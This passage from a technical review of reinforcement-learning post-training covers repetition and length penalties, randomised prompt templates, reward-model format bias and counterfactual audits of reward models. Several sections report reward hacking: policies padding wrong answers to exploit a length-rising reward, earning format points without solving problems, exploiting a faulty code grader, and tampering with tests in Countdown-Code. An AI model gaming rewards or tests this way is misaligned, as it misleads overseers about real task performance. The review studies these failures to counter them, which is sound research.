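A length penalty lowers the reward equally for a loop and a careful derivation of the same length. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a trajectory-length penalty to discourage both repetitive and overlong answers. Penalising repetition itself requires detecting it, and repetition takes several forms. A looping policy writes the same text until it hits the token limit. A padding policy restates what it has already written because longer answers receive higher rewards. A policy with stock phrases ends its answers normally but keeps reusing the same wording.

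### What lets repetition continue

Language models can start looping without being rewarded for it, because they tend to continue patterns in their own text. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed eleven models the same sentences up to 200 times and recorded the probability of each next token. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few repetitions. For half of the sentences, every token had a probability of at least 0.9 after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. Top-p sampling, a common setting that discards unlikely tokens, then leaves only the repeated token to choose from if its threshold is 0.9, so the loop can't end while the probabilities stay that high.

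Training may do little to discourage looping. An output that loops until it hits the length limit usually earns no reward, but the original GRPO rule averages the loss over the output's tokens, so each of its thousands of tokens gets only a small penalty. Masking truncated answers removes even that penalty. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on transcribing documents, also points out that a reward made only of scores doesn't penalise repetition. If the reward checks only whether each required sentence appears, a transcript earns the same reward whether it contains the sentence once or fifty times.

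Padding needs a reward that rises with length. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, created one deliberately, because they wanted the policy to think longer about problems it was getting wrong. Their cosine reward for an answer of $\ell$ tokens, with a limit of $L$, is

$$R(\ell)=r_L+\frac{r_0-r_L}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi\ell}{L}\Big)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward just before the limit. (This follows their definitions; the formula as printed swaps the two.) The reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as it gets longer, while the reward for a wrong one rises from −10 to 0. An answer that hits the limit gets −10.

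Under Yeo and colleagues' reward, which has a limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens gets −8.54 and one of 10,752 tokens gets −1.46. A policy that can't solve the problem therefore gains about seven points by writing 7,000 more tokens of anything, as long as it stops before the limit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on this reward, after fine-tuning it on long reasoning from a larger model. With enough training, the policy lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which they counted as a sign that the policy was trying another approach, became rarer.

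Stock phrases, by contrast, persist because every token in a GRPO rollout shares one advantage. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, training therefore reinforces a filler phrase in a winning answer as strongly as the step that solved the problem. If every rollout for a prompt contains the phrase, it can't explain any difference between their rewards, so comparing them creates no pressure to remove it.

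LLM judges may not penalise repeated wording either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured n-gram repetition, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. Qwen3-4B's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with rubric scores as the reward. The paper's own method, which combines a curriculum with pairwise comparisons, brought the score down to 7.52, but this result doesn't show which of the two changes lowered it.

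### Counting repeated n-grams

A simple repetition penalty compares the number of different n-grams with the total. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, uses

$$P=\lambda\left(1-\frac{U_n}{T_n}\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the number of n-grams in the answer, $U_n$ is the number of different ones, $n=3$ and $\lambda=-1$.

If each word counts as a token, the looping sentence "add them and check the sum check the sum check the sum" has 12 tokens. They form 10 three-word runs, 6 of them different, so the penalty is $-(1-6/10)=-0.4$.

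The penalty also lowers the reward for good lists. "The square of 2 is even the square of 4 is even the square of 6 is even" contains 16 three-word runs, 12 of them different, and loses 0.25. With $n=6$ the list loses nothing, because every six-word run contains one of the numbers and no two runs match. The loop still loses 0.14. Longer n-grams therefore reduce false alarms but miss short loops and most stock phrases.

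A threshold is another way to allow ordinary reuse. *SimPOTrans* (2026), which trains a model to translate live speech, penalises overlap between adjacent outputs only when it exceeds 0.65. The threshold is especially useful under GRPO, where normalisation can enlarge small differences in penalty, because rollouts below it receive no penalty at all.

*ReasonXL* (2026) counts several patterns: repeated runs of one to five tokens, any token that makes up more than 15% of the answer, and four or more identical characters in a row. Checking for more patterns catches more repetition but creates more chances for false positives. For example, the last rule, as described, would flag the zeros in 10000.

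### Charging the whole answer or the repeated tokens

A penalty on the whole answer also discourages any sound reasoning that came before the loop. Yeo and colleagues instead penalise only the repeated tokens. Their algorithm moves a window of $n$ tokens through the answer and gives every token in the window a reward of −0.05 if the same sequence has already occurred. A token in several repeated windows receives the penalty only once. In the looping sentence above, with $n=3$, the first six words receive no penalty and the last six receive −0.05 each. They used $n=40$ in training, so a ten-token phrase has to appear five times in a row before any token receives a penalty.

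PPO then passes each charge back to earlier tokens. Yeo and colleagues gave each type of reward its own discount factor, $\gamma_m$, which sets how far back it reaches:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\,r_{m,t+l}-V(s_t)$$

Here $m$ is the type of reward, such as correctness or repetition, and $V(s_t)$ is the value network's prediction. With $\gamma_m=0.99$, a penalty of 0.05 shrinks to 0.018 after 100 tokens and almost disappears after 500. With $\gamma_m=1$ it never shrinks, so a loop of 1,000 penalised tokens would subtract 50 points from the future reward of every token before it, far more than the 2 points available for a correct answer.

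The table gives accuracy in percent for different repetition discounts, with no discount on correctness.

| Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 (none) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the repetition penalty more effectively, but the benchmark scores support only a slight reduction. A factor of 0.999 did best on three of the four tests, while 0.99 beat no discount only on MATH-500. The correctness reward needs a higher factor than 0.99. When both the penalty and the correctness reward used 0.99, MATH-500 accuracy fell to 47.9%, and the policy abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer.

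They tested the penalty directly by comparing two runs with the cosine reward, and the run with the penalty produced shorter answers and did better on the benchmarks than the run without it. They also found that low training accuracy called for a stronger penalty. That fits the reward formula, since only wrong answers gain from length.

GRPO needs a modification to penalise individual tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) rescales the advantages of particular tokens, so that training can suppress the words that trigger needless reasoning while still reinforcing the rest of a good answer. This method suits stock phrases, but someone has to list them beforehand.

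*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on each repeated step with software agents. It counts a loop when an agent repeats a tool call and gets the same result. Training Qwen3-8B using GRPO with this penalty cut the share of tasks containing a loop from 57.3% to 15.0%. The paper's own method cut it to 6.1% by training on pairs of a looping action and the agent's first later action that broke the loop, which give the policy an alternative to looping as well as discouraging it.

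### How far the KL penalty helps

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists repetition among the standard ways a run fails. The reward stays flat or rises, the KL divergence from the reference model grows, and the score from a separate LLM judge falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. Verma attributes this to a reward for surface features combined with a weak KL penalty, and recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005 and penalties for repetition and overlong answers.

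Yeo and colleagues' policy repeated itself with a coefficient of 0.01, so a value above Verma's minimum doesn't always prevent repetition. The two values aren't strictly comparable, though, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the algorithm and the scale of the reward.

Chen and Wang's measurements suggest a reason. After a few repetitions, even an ordinary model gives the next one a very high probability, so a looping policy differs little from the reference model and incurs little KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each token in a loop a probability of 0.99 and the policy gives it 0.999. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for looping for 1,000 tokens is 0.09 points. Under the cosine reward, adding 1,000 tokens to a wrong answer about half the maximum length raises the reward by about 1.1 points.

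The reference model gives the first few repeats a lower probability than later ones, so the KL penalty per token is higher at the start of a loop. If this reasoning is right, the KL penalty mainly deters policies from entering loops, and a policy that has learned to enter them anyway needs a separate penalty for repetition.

### Stopping loops during sampling

Training software can also stop a loop before it fills the context window. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a rule that halts generation once 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. The developers found that simple string matching couldn't handle the variety of repetition patterns. They wanted to prevent loops rather than penalise them afterwards, because very long repetitive answers produced large gradients that could destabilise training.

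When the developers raised the output limit in steps from 40,000 tokens towards 80,000, the ends of answers degenerated into garbled text late in training at each new limit. They traced this to wrong answers growing in length faster than correct ones, which concentrated negative updates on the last part of the window. They responded with early stopping, a different way of averaging the loss and tighter limits on updates, so the report doesn't show how much early stopping contributed.

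A rule based on probability can miss a loop that has one less predictable token per cycle, such as a changing number, because that token keeps resetting the count. A long verbatim copy of a file could also trigger the rule by mistake, even if the user asked for it.

Halting a loop saves computing time, but it teaches the policy to avoid loops only if the halted answer gets a low score. *Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) gave zero reward to any document transcription that reached the token limit without ending. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the share of looping pages from about 0.9% to 3.2% in the 2-billion-parameter model, and GRPO lowered it to 0.7%. The reward also included deductions for heavy repetition and malformed output, so the zero-reward rule may not be the only cause of the drop.

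Reaching the limit is only a rough sign of a loop, since a valid transcription can be very long and a loop can end by itself. Nonesung and colleagues therefore used the text itself to detect loops when they evaluated the model. They flagged a page if any of these held:

- The output had 30 or more lines with text on them, and over half of those lines were identical.
- The same string of 6 to 80 characters occurred 15 times or more without a break.
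- The output was longer than 3,000 bytes, and compression shrank it to under 8% of its size.

*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) uses a similar text check in its training reward. An answer within the token limit gets zero reward if it ends with a short unit repeated too many times in a row.

### Penalties that act only on sampling

Many text-generation programs have a repetition penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. It doesn't change the policy's weights or the reward, but it can still help users. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested one with a pruned model on programming problems. A fixed deduction for every token that had appeared in the last 20,480 tokens cut the number of loops that reached the limit from 44 to 25 and raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 86. The software's default window of 64 tokens would have been shorter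 than many of the repeated blocks.

In the *DeLoop* study, however, a filter that blocked repeated tool calls and returned the earlier result did not reduce Qwen3-8B's tendency to propose repeated calls. The model proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the filter. Training on the loop-breaking pairs lowered the rate to 13.6%.

Using such a guard while collecting training rollouts can leave training with little evidence of the repetition the policy would otherwise produce, because the scorer receives cleaned-up answers. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) turned its guard off during sampling for this reason, after finding repeated eight-token runs in 46% of its model's answers. It also warns against overcorrection, because reducing repetition further squeezed out the model's thinking.

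### Useful repetition and reworded padding

Code reuses variable names, table rows share a structure, and lines of a proof often repeat most of the previous line. Chen and Wang measured the harm from penalising such repetition at sampling time. They tested DRY, a popular sampler whose penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated match, and a replacement that counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. The copying tasks in the table require verbatim repetition.

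| Sampler | Loops reaching the limit, of 1,800 outputs | Accuracy on mathematics | Copying tasks completed, of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 319 | baseline | 246 |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower | 46 |
| Count of recurrences | 1 | about the same | 138 |

DRY penalises matches as short as three tokens, which lowers accuracy because mathematical derivations constantly reuse short expressions. Counting how often long matches recur stopped almost every endless loop without this loss, though it still interfered with copying. These results concern sampling, but a training-time penalty on short matches would probably discourage the same useful reuse. It would also be harder to undo, because users can switch off a sampler setting but not behaviour the model has learned.

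Developers can check for this before training by running the penalty on correct code, tables, proofs and lists. *OCRia-1* tests every term in its reward on constructed answers this way.

N-gram penalties also miss repetition that is paraphrased. "Check the sum verify the total confirm the result" contains no repeated three-word run, so it receives no penalty. This matters in practice because *ENTRA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B writes many verification steps with very similar meanings.

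*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) combines a thresholded n-gram penalty with a penalty for repeated meaning. The second penalty matches each sentence with the most similar earlier one and grows each time the policy restates the same sentence. *CoTJudger* (2026) uses a language model to find redundant steps and instructs it that a step producing a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. This exception is important because a second check that catches an error may be worded almost exactly like one that finds nothing.

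*SD-E²* (2026) rewards semantic diversity, measured with a small sentence encoder, instead of penalising repetition. A policy could exploit that reward by adding digressions, just as it could evade an n-gram penalty by rewording its padding. Tracking n-gram repetition, semantic redundancy and answer length together would help expose reworded padding, because n-gram repetition would fall while the other two stayed high.

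## Randomising the prompt format during training

Most training runs use the same prompt template for every question, such as an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The policy can then learn habits that increase its reward only with that wording and layout. Drawing the template at random from a pool makes such habits less useful. Length and repetition penalties target faults that someone has already noticed, but randomisation does not require identifying faults first because it changes the wording around the question instead of the reward.

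### What a policy learns from a single template

A template can greatly change a model's accuracy even before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data included questions followed directly by answers, which would make the bare question the most familiar format.

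They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with Dr. GRPO in the same three formats. Before training, it scored 33.1% with the bare question, 24.2% with Qwen's template and 7.9% with DeepSeek-R1's. After training on suitable questions, all three policies scored near 40%. The run with DeepSeek-R1's template gained by far the most, but much of that gain only repaired damage from the template. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on grade-school problems much easier than the test questions, which suggests that training mostly brought out ability the model already had.

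In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a policy trained with GRPO on a reward for format alone did as well for the first 15 steps as one rewarded for correct answers. The paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. The format-only policy then barely improved, even after 100 steps. A quick rise in accuracy at the start of training may therefore mean only that the policy has learned to present answers in the expected way.

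Such gains may not carry over to other wordings. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes a vision-language model that beat its base model on the training template but did much worse when given the same question in a different template. The paper points out that a reward measured on one template can't show whether the model is reasoning soundly or has learned behaviour that works only with that template.

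Sensitivity to the prompt template also depends on the training method. *RLPR* (2025) compared two methods that replace the answer checker with the policy's own probabilities, using three templates. One performed consistently with all three, but the other, VeriFree, lost 8.0 points with the template from its own paper.

### Format rewards without correct answers

Many recipes add a small reward for following the requested layout. Verma describes a common result in which the format reward climbs to its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stays at exactly zero, because the policy learns to put a number in a box before it can solve the problems.

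GRPO can reinforce formatting as strongly as correctness because it normalises rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, but two of them use the box, which is worth 0.1 points. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers were correct and two were wrong. Once all four wrong answers use the box, their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from them.

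Verma's fix is to multiply the format reward by correctness instead of adding it, so a wrong answer gets no reward for its layout. This removes the incentive to get the format right without the answer, but it doesn't help the policy find its first correct answer, since a group of wrong answers now gives no signal. To help with that, Verma recommends partial credit for answers that come close.

If the wrong format scores zero, multiplying correctness by the format score gives a correct answer in the wrong format the same reward as a wrong answer. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* calls this "reward entanglement". A reward of correctness × (1 + 0.1 × format) would reward correct answers in any format and give wrong answers nothing. GRPO would still magnify the format bonus in groups where every answer is correct, but the model could no longer earn that bonus without solving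 the problem.

### Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization

The most detailed test of randomised templates is *PrAg-PO* (Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization), in which Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 8,523 mathematics problems.

They began with 13 templates from Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and other open projects. Some require tagged sections, and some leave the layout free. Others include instructions for the policy to check its work in a separate section or start its answer with "Let's think step by step". For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they expanded the pool to 35, mostly with templates written by a proprietary language model. They left out the self-checking templates for this model because its responses already expressed frequent self-doubt, and those templates slightly lowered its training accuracy.

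For each question, the software draws one template at random and samples eight rollouts with it. All eight share the template so that their rewards are comparable. If a group instead mixed four rollouts from an easy template with four from a hard one, the policy might solve the question three times with the easy template and once with the hard one. Correct answers would get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so answers to the easy template would average +0.5 and answers to the hard one −0.5. Training would then reinforce some text only because its template was easier. This effect should roughly cancel over many samples, but it adds noise to every update. With separate groups, the advantages average zero within each template.

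Each rollout earns 0 or 1 for accuracy and between 0 and 1 for format, with a format rule matched to its template. Of the original 13 templates:

- Six have rules that count tags. In a template with four tags, each tag that appears exactly once earns 0.25, whatever the order.
- Two have rules that look for the phrase "The final answer is:".
- Five impose no rule and always give 1, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average.

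Each update uses 32 questions, which is about two and a half per template in the smaller pool. The method has no KL penalty and averages the loss over tokens, as DAPO does.

Lu and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the gradient for template $k$ into two parts:

$$G_k(\theta)=G_{\text{shared}}(\theta)+\xi_k(\theta), \qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k(\theta)=G_{\text{shared}}(\theta)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k(\theta)$$

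Here $K$ is the number of templates, $G_{\text{shared}}$ is the part that improves reasoning with every template, and $\xi_k$ is the part due to one template's wording, layout or format rule. A policy trained on one template follows that template's $\xi_k$ at every step. If the template-specific parts point in different directions, averaging over templates cancels them and leaves the shared part. Lu and colleagues call complete cancellation an idealised case and say it is enough for the template-specific parts to agree less with one another than the shared parts do.

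However, if a habit raises the reward under one template and has no effect under the others, averaging over 13 templates reduces the extra reward to a thirteenth but doesn't cancel it. The template is also part of the policy's input, so the policy can learn to use the habit only with that template.

### Results on three small models

The first number in each table cell is the mean of five benchmark scores. The second is accuracy over all the questions together, which gives larger benchmarks more weight. The PrAg-PO results come from the checkpoint with the highest benchmark mean.

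| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6, 48.4 | 44.1, 49.6 | 45.2, 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8, 56.5 | 54.4, 57.6 | 58.2, 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7, 54.1 | 53.9, 60.7 | 56.2, 60.7 |

The evidence is strongest for the DeepSeek model, which beat DAPO on all five benchmarks. The lead on Qwen3-1.7B is more fragile, because two more correct answers on AIME 2024 (30 questions) and two more on AMC 2023 (40 questions) account for essentially all of the 2.3-point gap in benchmark means. When all the questions are pooled, this checkpoint only ties with DAPO, though an earlier one reached 62.0%.

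Lu and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores. This favours PrAg-PO somewhat, because a longer run offers more checkpoints to choose from. The baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving for longer. In the longest case, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its best checkpoints came at steps 2,480 and 2,720. PrAg-PO can still collapse if training continues long enough.

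PrAg-PO's extra stability doesn't seem to come from more random outputs. Its token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token, fluctuated less than under DAPO but was not consistently higher. Lu and colleagues also delayed collapse in GRPO by raising its KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.04, but accuracy was much lower than with PrAg-PO.

Varying the prompts was not enough without the format rewards. The policy mostly wrote free-form answers, regardless of the format specified in the template. Its accuracy stayed below that of the full method, and it collapsed at about 1,500 steps.

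This is consistent with *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025), which studied small models pretrained from scratch. The pretraining data included solutions in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in prose. When rewarded only for correct answers, the models quickly settled on one format, usually the most accurate. In one case a model settled on the less accurate of two code formats, and its accuracy fell. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in another format. A policy that is not rewarded for variety tends to lose it, so the format rewards in PrAg-PO probably keep the outputs varied as well as enforcing the instructions.

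After training with PrAg-PO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B performed about equally well with different templates. Its accuracy had depended heavily on the template before this training, so the result is good evidence of robustness to wording.

Format rules can also do harm. To stop the policy from adding gibberish, Lu and colleagues withheld the format reward if it wrote more than 70 characters after its boxed answer. The rule led to early collapse and much lower accuracy. Simple rules that gave partial credit for each tag worked better.

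Under PrAg-PO, the policy still has an incentive to earn format points with wrong answers. If the format and correctness rewards are added together, as the description suggests, a wrong answer with every tag scores the same as a correct answer without tags. The method depends on problems that the policy can sometimes solve.

### Randomised tools and layouts in K2-Horizon

Large training projects now vary much more than the instruction alone. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. For single-turn reasoning tasks, the developers paired 30 system prompts with three answer formats, giving 90 combinations. The prompts ask for different amounts of reasoning, different structures or explicit self-checking. The three formats are a multiple-choice option, a short free-form answer, and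 structured output in Python, Markdown or JSON.

For search and tool-use data, they randomised the names of the tools, the names and order of the parameters, the descriptions, the layout of the results and the way to submit a final answer. Because the interface differs in each example, the model has to read the definitions it receives instead of memorising how to call each tool, as it could with a single interface.

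The developers also did this during reinforcement learning for the search and office-work versions of the largest model. As in PrAg-PO, all the rollouts in a GRPO group shared one interface. The search version used 32 rollouts per prompt, and the software picked each task's interface from a pool by a fixed rule.

Randomisation can introduce faults if some versions of the prompt leave out information. In another part of the project, K2-Horizon's developers combined three ways of presenting tools with three ways of calling them. Some of the shorter presentations omitted details, and the model sometimes supplied the field "date_of_birth" where the tool required "dob". Fixing the omission raised accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 74.65% to 76.98%, averaged over six of the nine combinations. With a fault like this, reinforcement learning would penalise the policy for failing to guess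 a field name it never saw.

The report's claim that randomised interfaces "should" make the model less sensitive to system prompts and tool formats is an expectation rather than a measured result. The report shows that randomisation is practical at large scale, but PrAg-PO gives better evidence of its effects.

### The reward model's own preference for a format

Wang, Shi and colleagues showed in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a learned reward model can prefer one form of answer, such as a diary entry or a technical article, whatever the prompt asks for. "Template" in the title refers to this form, not to the wording around the question.

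The problem starts with the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares only answers to the same prompt. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, as $C(x)$ for prompt $x$. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer together, so it may attach this constant to whatever the answers to that prompt have in common:

$$r(x,y)=r'(x,y)+C(x,\bar y)$$

where $r'$ is the score without the bias and $\bar y$ stands for the typical answer to $x$. Suppose the training data contains only articles for prompts that ask for articles, and only adverts for prompts that ask for adverts. No pair then shows the reward model that an advert is better when the user wants an advert.

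Wang and colleagues built a dataset of this kind with 50,000 prompt–answer pairs in 20 formats. A standard reward model trained on it gave technical articles unusually high scores. For a prompt asking for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, it scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advert (−3.15). A policy trained to maximise these scores would learn to write technical articles when users ask for adverts.

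Their remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a small output layer that predicts $C$ from the last token of the prompt. An extra term in the reward model's loss keeps this prediction close to the scores of both answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal L_c=\big(r(x,y_w)-C\big)^2+\big(r(x,y_l)-C\big)^2$$

PPO then uses $r-C$ as the reward. In the advertising example, the calibrated model preferred the advert, at −4.19 against −5.76.

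That change of order must come from the way the extra loss term changed the reward model during training. The subtraction can't have caused it, because the added layer takes only the prompt as input, so subtracting its prediction shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt by the same amount. Under GRPO, the shift would cancel out, because the group average contains it too. Under PPO, the subtraction may still help by making scores more comparable across prompts.

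Calibration had mixed results when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO against each reward model. It raised the score on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered the average on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrected for length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. Plain calibration also lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0%, while the length-correcting version reached 88.2% with the standard settings. These benchmarks don't measure how often the trained policy writes in the wrong format, so they are only indirect evidence about the original problem.

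If the reward model prefers articles whatever format the prompt requests, randomising that format won't fix the bias, because the policy can write an article for every prompt.

### Features that every template rewards

PrAg-PO improved stability and accuracy using a verifiable reward, and no published experiment appears to test whether randomised templates reduce exploitation of a learned reward model. K2-Horizon comes close, since it varied the interface on office-work tasks scored by an LLM judge, but it had no fixed-interface run for comparison, so it can't show whether the policy exploited the judge less.

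*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured reward hacking under different system prompts. Its policy wrote code for a faulty grader that accepted any test function the policy had defined itself, provided it ran without error. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt that matched training. A regularisation method called PPR suppressed the hacking under every prompt tested and kept the accuracy gains. This shows that training can reduce hacking across prompts, but PPR is not template randomisation, and the reward was not learned.

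It follows from the gradient argument that randomisation can't remove a feature that earns reward with every template, because averaging preserves anything the templates have in common, whether useful or not. Lu and colleagues describe the shared part of the gradient as the part that improves reasoning, but if a reward model favours long answers with all 35 templates, the shared part also includes the preference for length.

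GRPO keeps such a preference at full strength even if its size varies between templates. In the earlier example of four equally good answers of 200 to 500 tokens, the longest got an advantage of +1.34 however slight the length bias was. It would get the same advantage under all 35 templates if the bias was always towards length. If the bias was towards length under 30 templates and towards brevity under five, the longest answer's average advantage would still be 25/35 of that, or +0.96. The policy could also learn to write long answers for the 30 templates and short ones for the other five.

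The reward model may receive only the original question and the answer, without the template. Its score for a given answer is then the same whichever template the policy received, so all of its biases apply to every template. In that case, randomisation can change the effect of those biases only by changing which answers the policy samples.

Training with a fixed prompt can sometimes confine a bad habit to that prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by tampering with the test. The researchers added a sentence pointing to this loophole to the training prompts. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the sentence and almost never when it didn't. The sentence determined where the cheating appeared but did not change the reward for it. Randomising the prompts could remove such a cue and make a rewarded habit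 more general, though habits can also spread beyond their original prompt without randomisation.

A direct test would be to train two policies with GRPO against the same reward model, one with a fixed template and one with a random template for each group. The reward model should have a known bias, such as a preference for length, and both policies should be tested on templates that neither has seen. If randomisation helps, the policy trained with random templates should show less of the feature the reward model favours, at the same level of quality. Under the averaging argument, the two policies should differ little if the bias is common to all the templates.

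## Testing a reward model for a suspected feature

Penalties and random templates limit the damage from a flawed reward without establishing what the flaw is. With a learned reward, a developer can often find out before training starts, because a reward model can score any text, including text written specially to expose a bias. An audit for one suspected feature goes in this order:

1. Name the feature precisely enough for two people to label the same answers with it.
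2. Measure how the feature correlates with reward in existing answers.
3. Build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in that feature only.
4. Compare the change in reward with what people prefer.
5. Repeat the comparison for each type of prompt.

If the suspected feature is named too loosely, the later steps can go wrong. "Verbose" might mean longer, more repetitive or more detailed, and a reward model may be right to reward detail.

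### Why correlation alone misleads

The quickest measurement compares the average reward of answers with the feature to that of answers without it. This helps in choosing which features to examine, but the two groups of answers may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative answers also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos would then appear to penalise negativity, even if sentiment had no effect on its scores.

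Pooling answers to different prompts causes another error. Suppose a short factual question has answers of 20 and 60 tokens, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. A request for an explanation has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, with rewards of 3.0 and 2.8. Across all four answers, length and reward have a correlation of 0.94. But the longer answer to each prompt gets the lower reward, and GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would train the policy to write less.

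Singhal and colleagues avoided this second error by computing correlations within sets of answers to the same prompt. This method still can't separate length from quality, since the longer answers in a set may also be better.

### Rewriting twice

Counterfactual pairs address both problems. Researchers usually make them by instructing a language model to rewrite an answer, changing one feature and nothing else. However, the rewrites also change other features. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos whatever the instruction.

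One experiment tested how much a rewrite's unintended changes can distort the measured effect of a feature. It used a feature that should have no effect on reward: whether a film review starts with a vowel. The experimenters added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero.

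The RATE protocol (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) always makes this second kind of comparison. Let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. For prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the estimated effect on the reward $r$ is

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the feature}\\[4pt] r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big)-r\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ lacks it}\end{cases}$$

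Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so any unintended changes it usually makes affect both scores and tend to cancel out. The average of $\delta_i$ estimates how much the feature itself changes the reward. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

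Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the feature's effect. The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones. Formality would then affect the reward differently in the cleaned-up texts than in the originals.

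The two texts in a pair have also been through the rewriter a different number of times. If each pass makes the prose a little blander, the difference between them will include the effect of one extra pass. The version with the feature gets the extra pass if the original had the feature; otherwise, the version without it does. This error cancels in the overall average if the starting set has equal numbers of originals with and without the feature, but not if every original lacks it.

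For several leading reward models of 2024, RATE gave much smaller length effects than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. But length is a hard case for their method, because shortening an answer deletes facts that lengthening it again can't restore, so the unintended changes do depend on the direction of the rewrite. The estimate also reflects what the rewriter adds, which may be more or less useful than a policy's padding. Even a small effect can matter once GRPO has normalised the rewards.

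A simpler edit is better when one is available. For instance, a program can delete the asterisks that mark bold text without changing any words.

### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

Counterfactual pairs show whether a feature changes the reward, but only a separate judgement of quality can show whether it should. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compare the reward model's choices with those of human annotators, using two rates. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most annotators prefer the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. For $N$ pairs,

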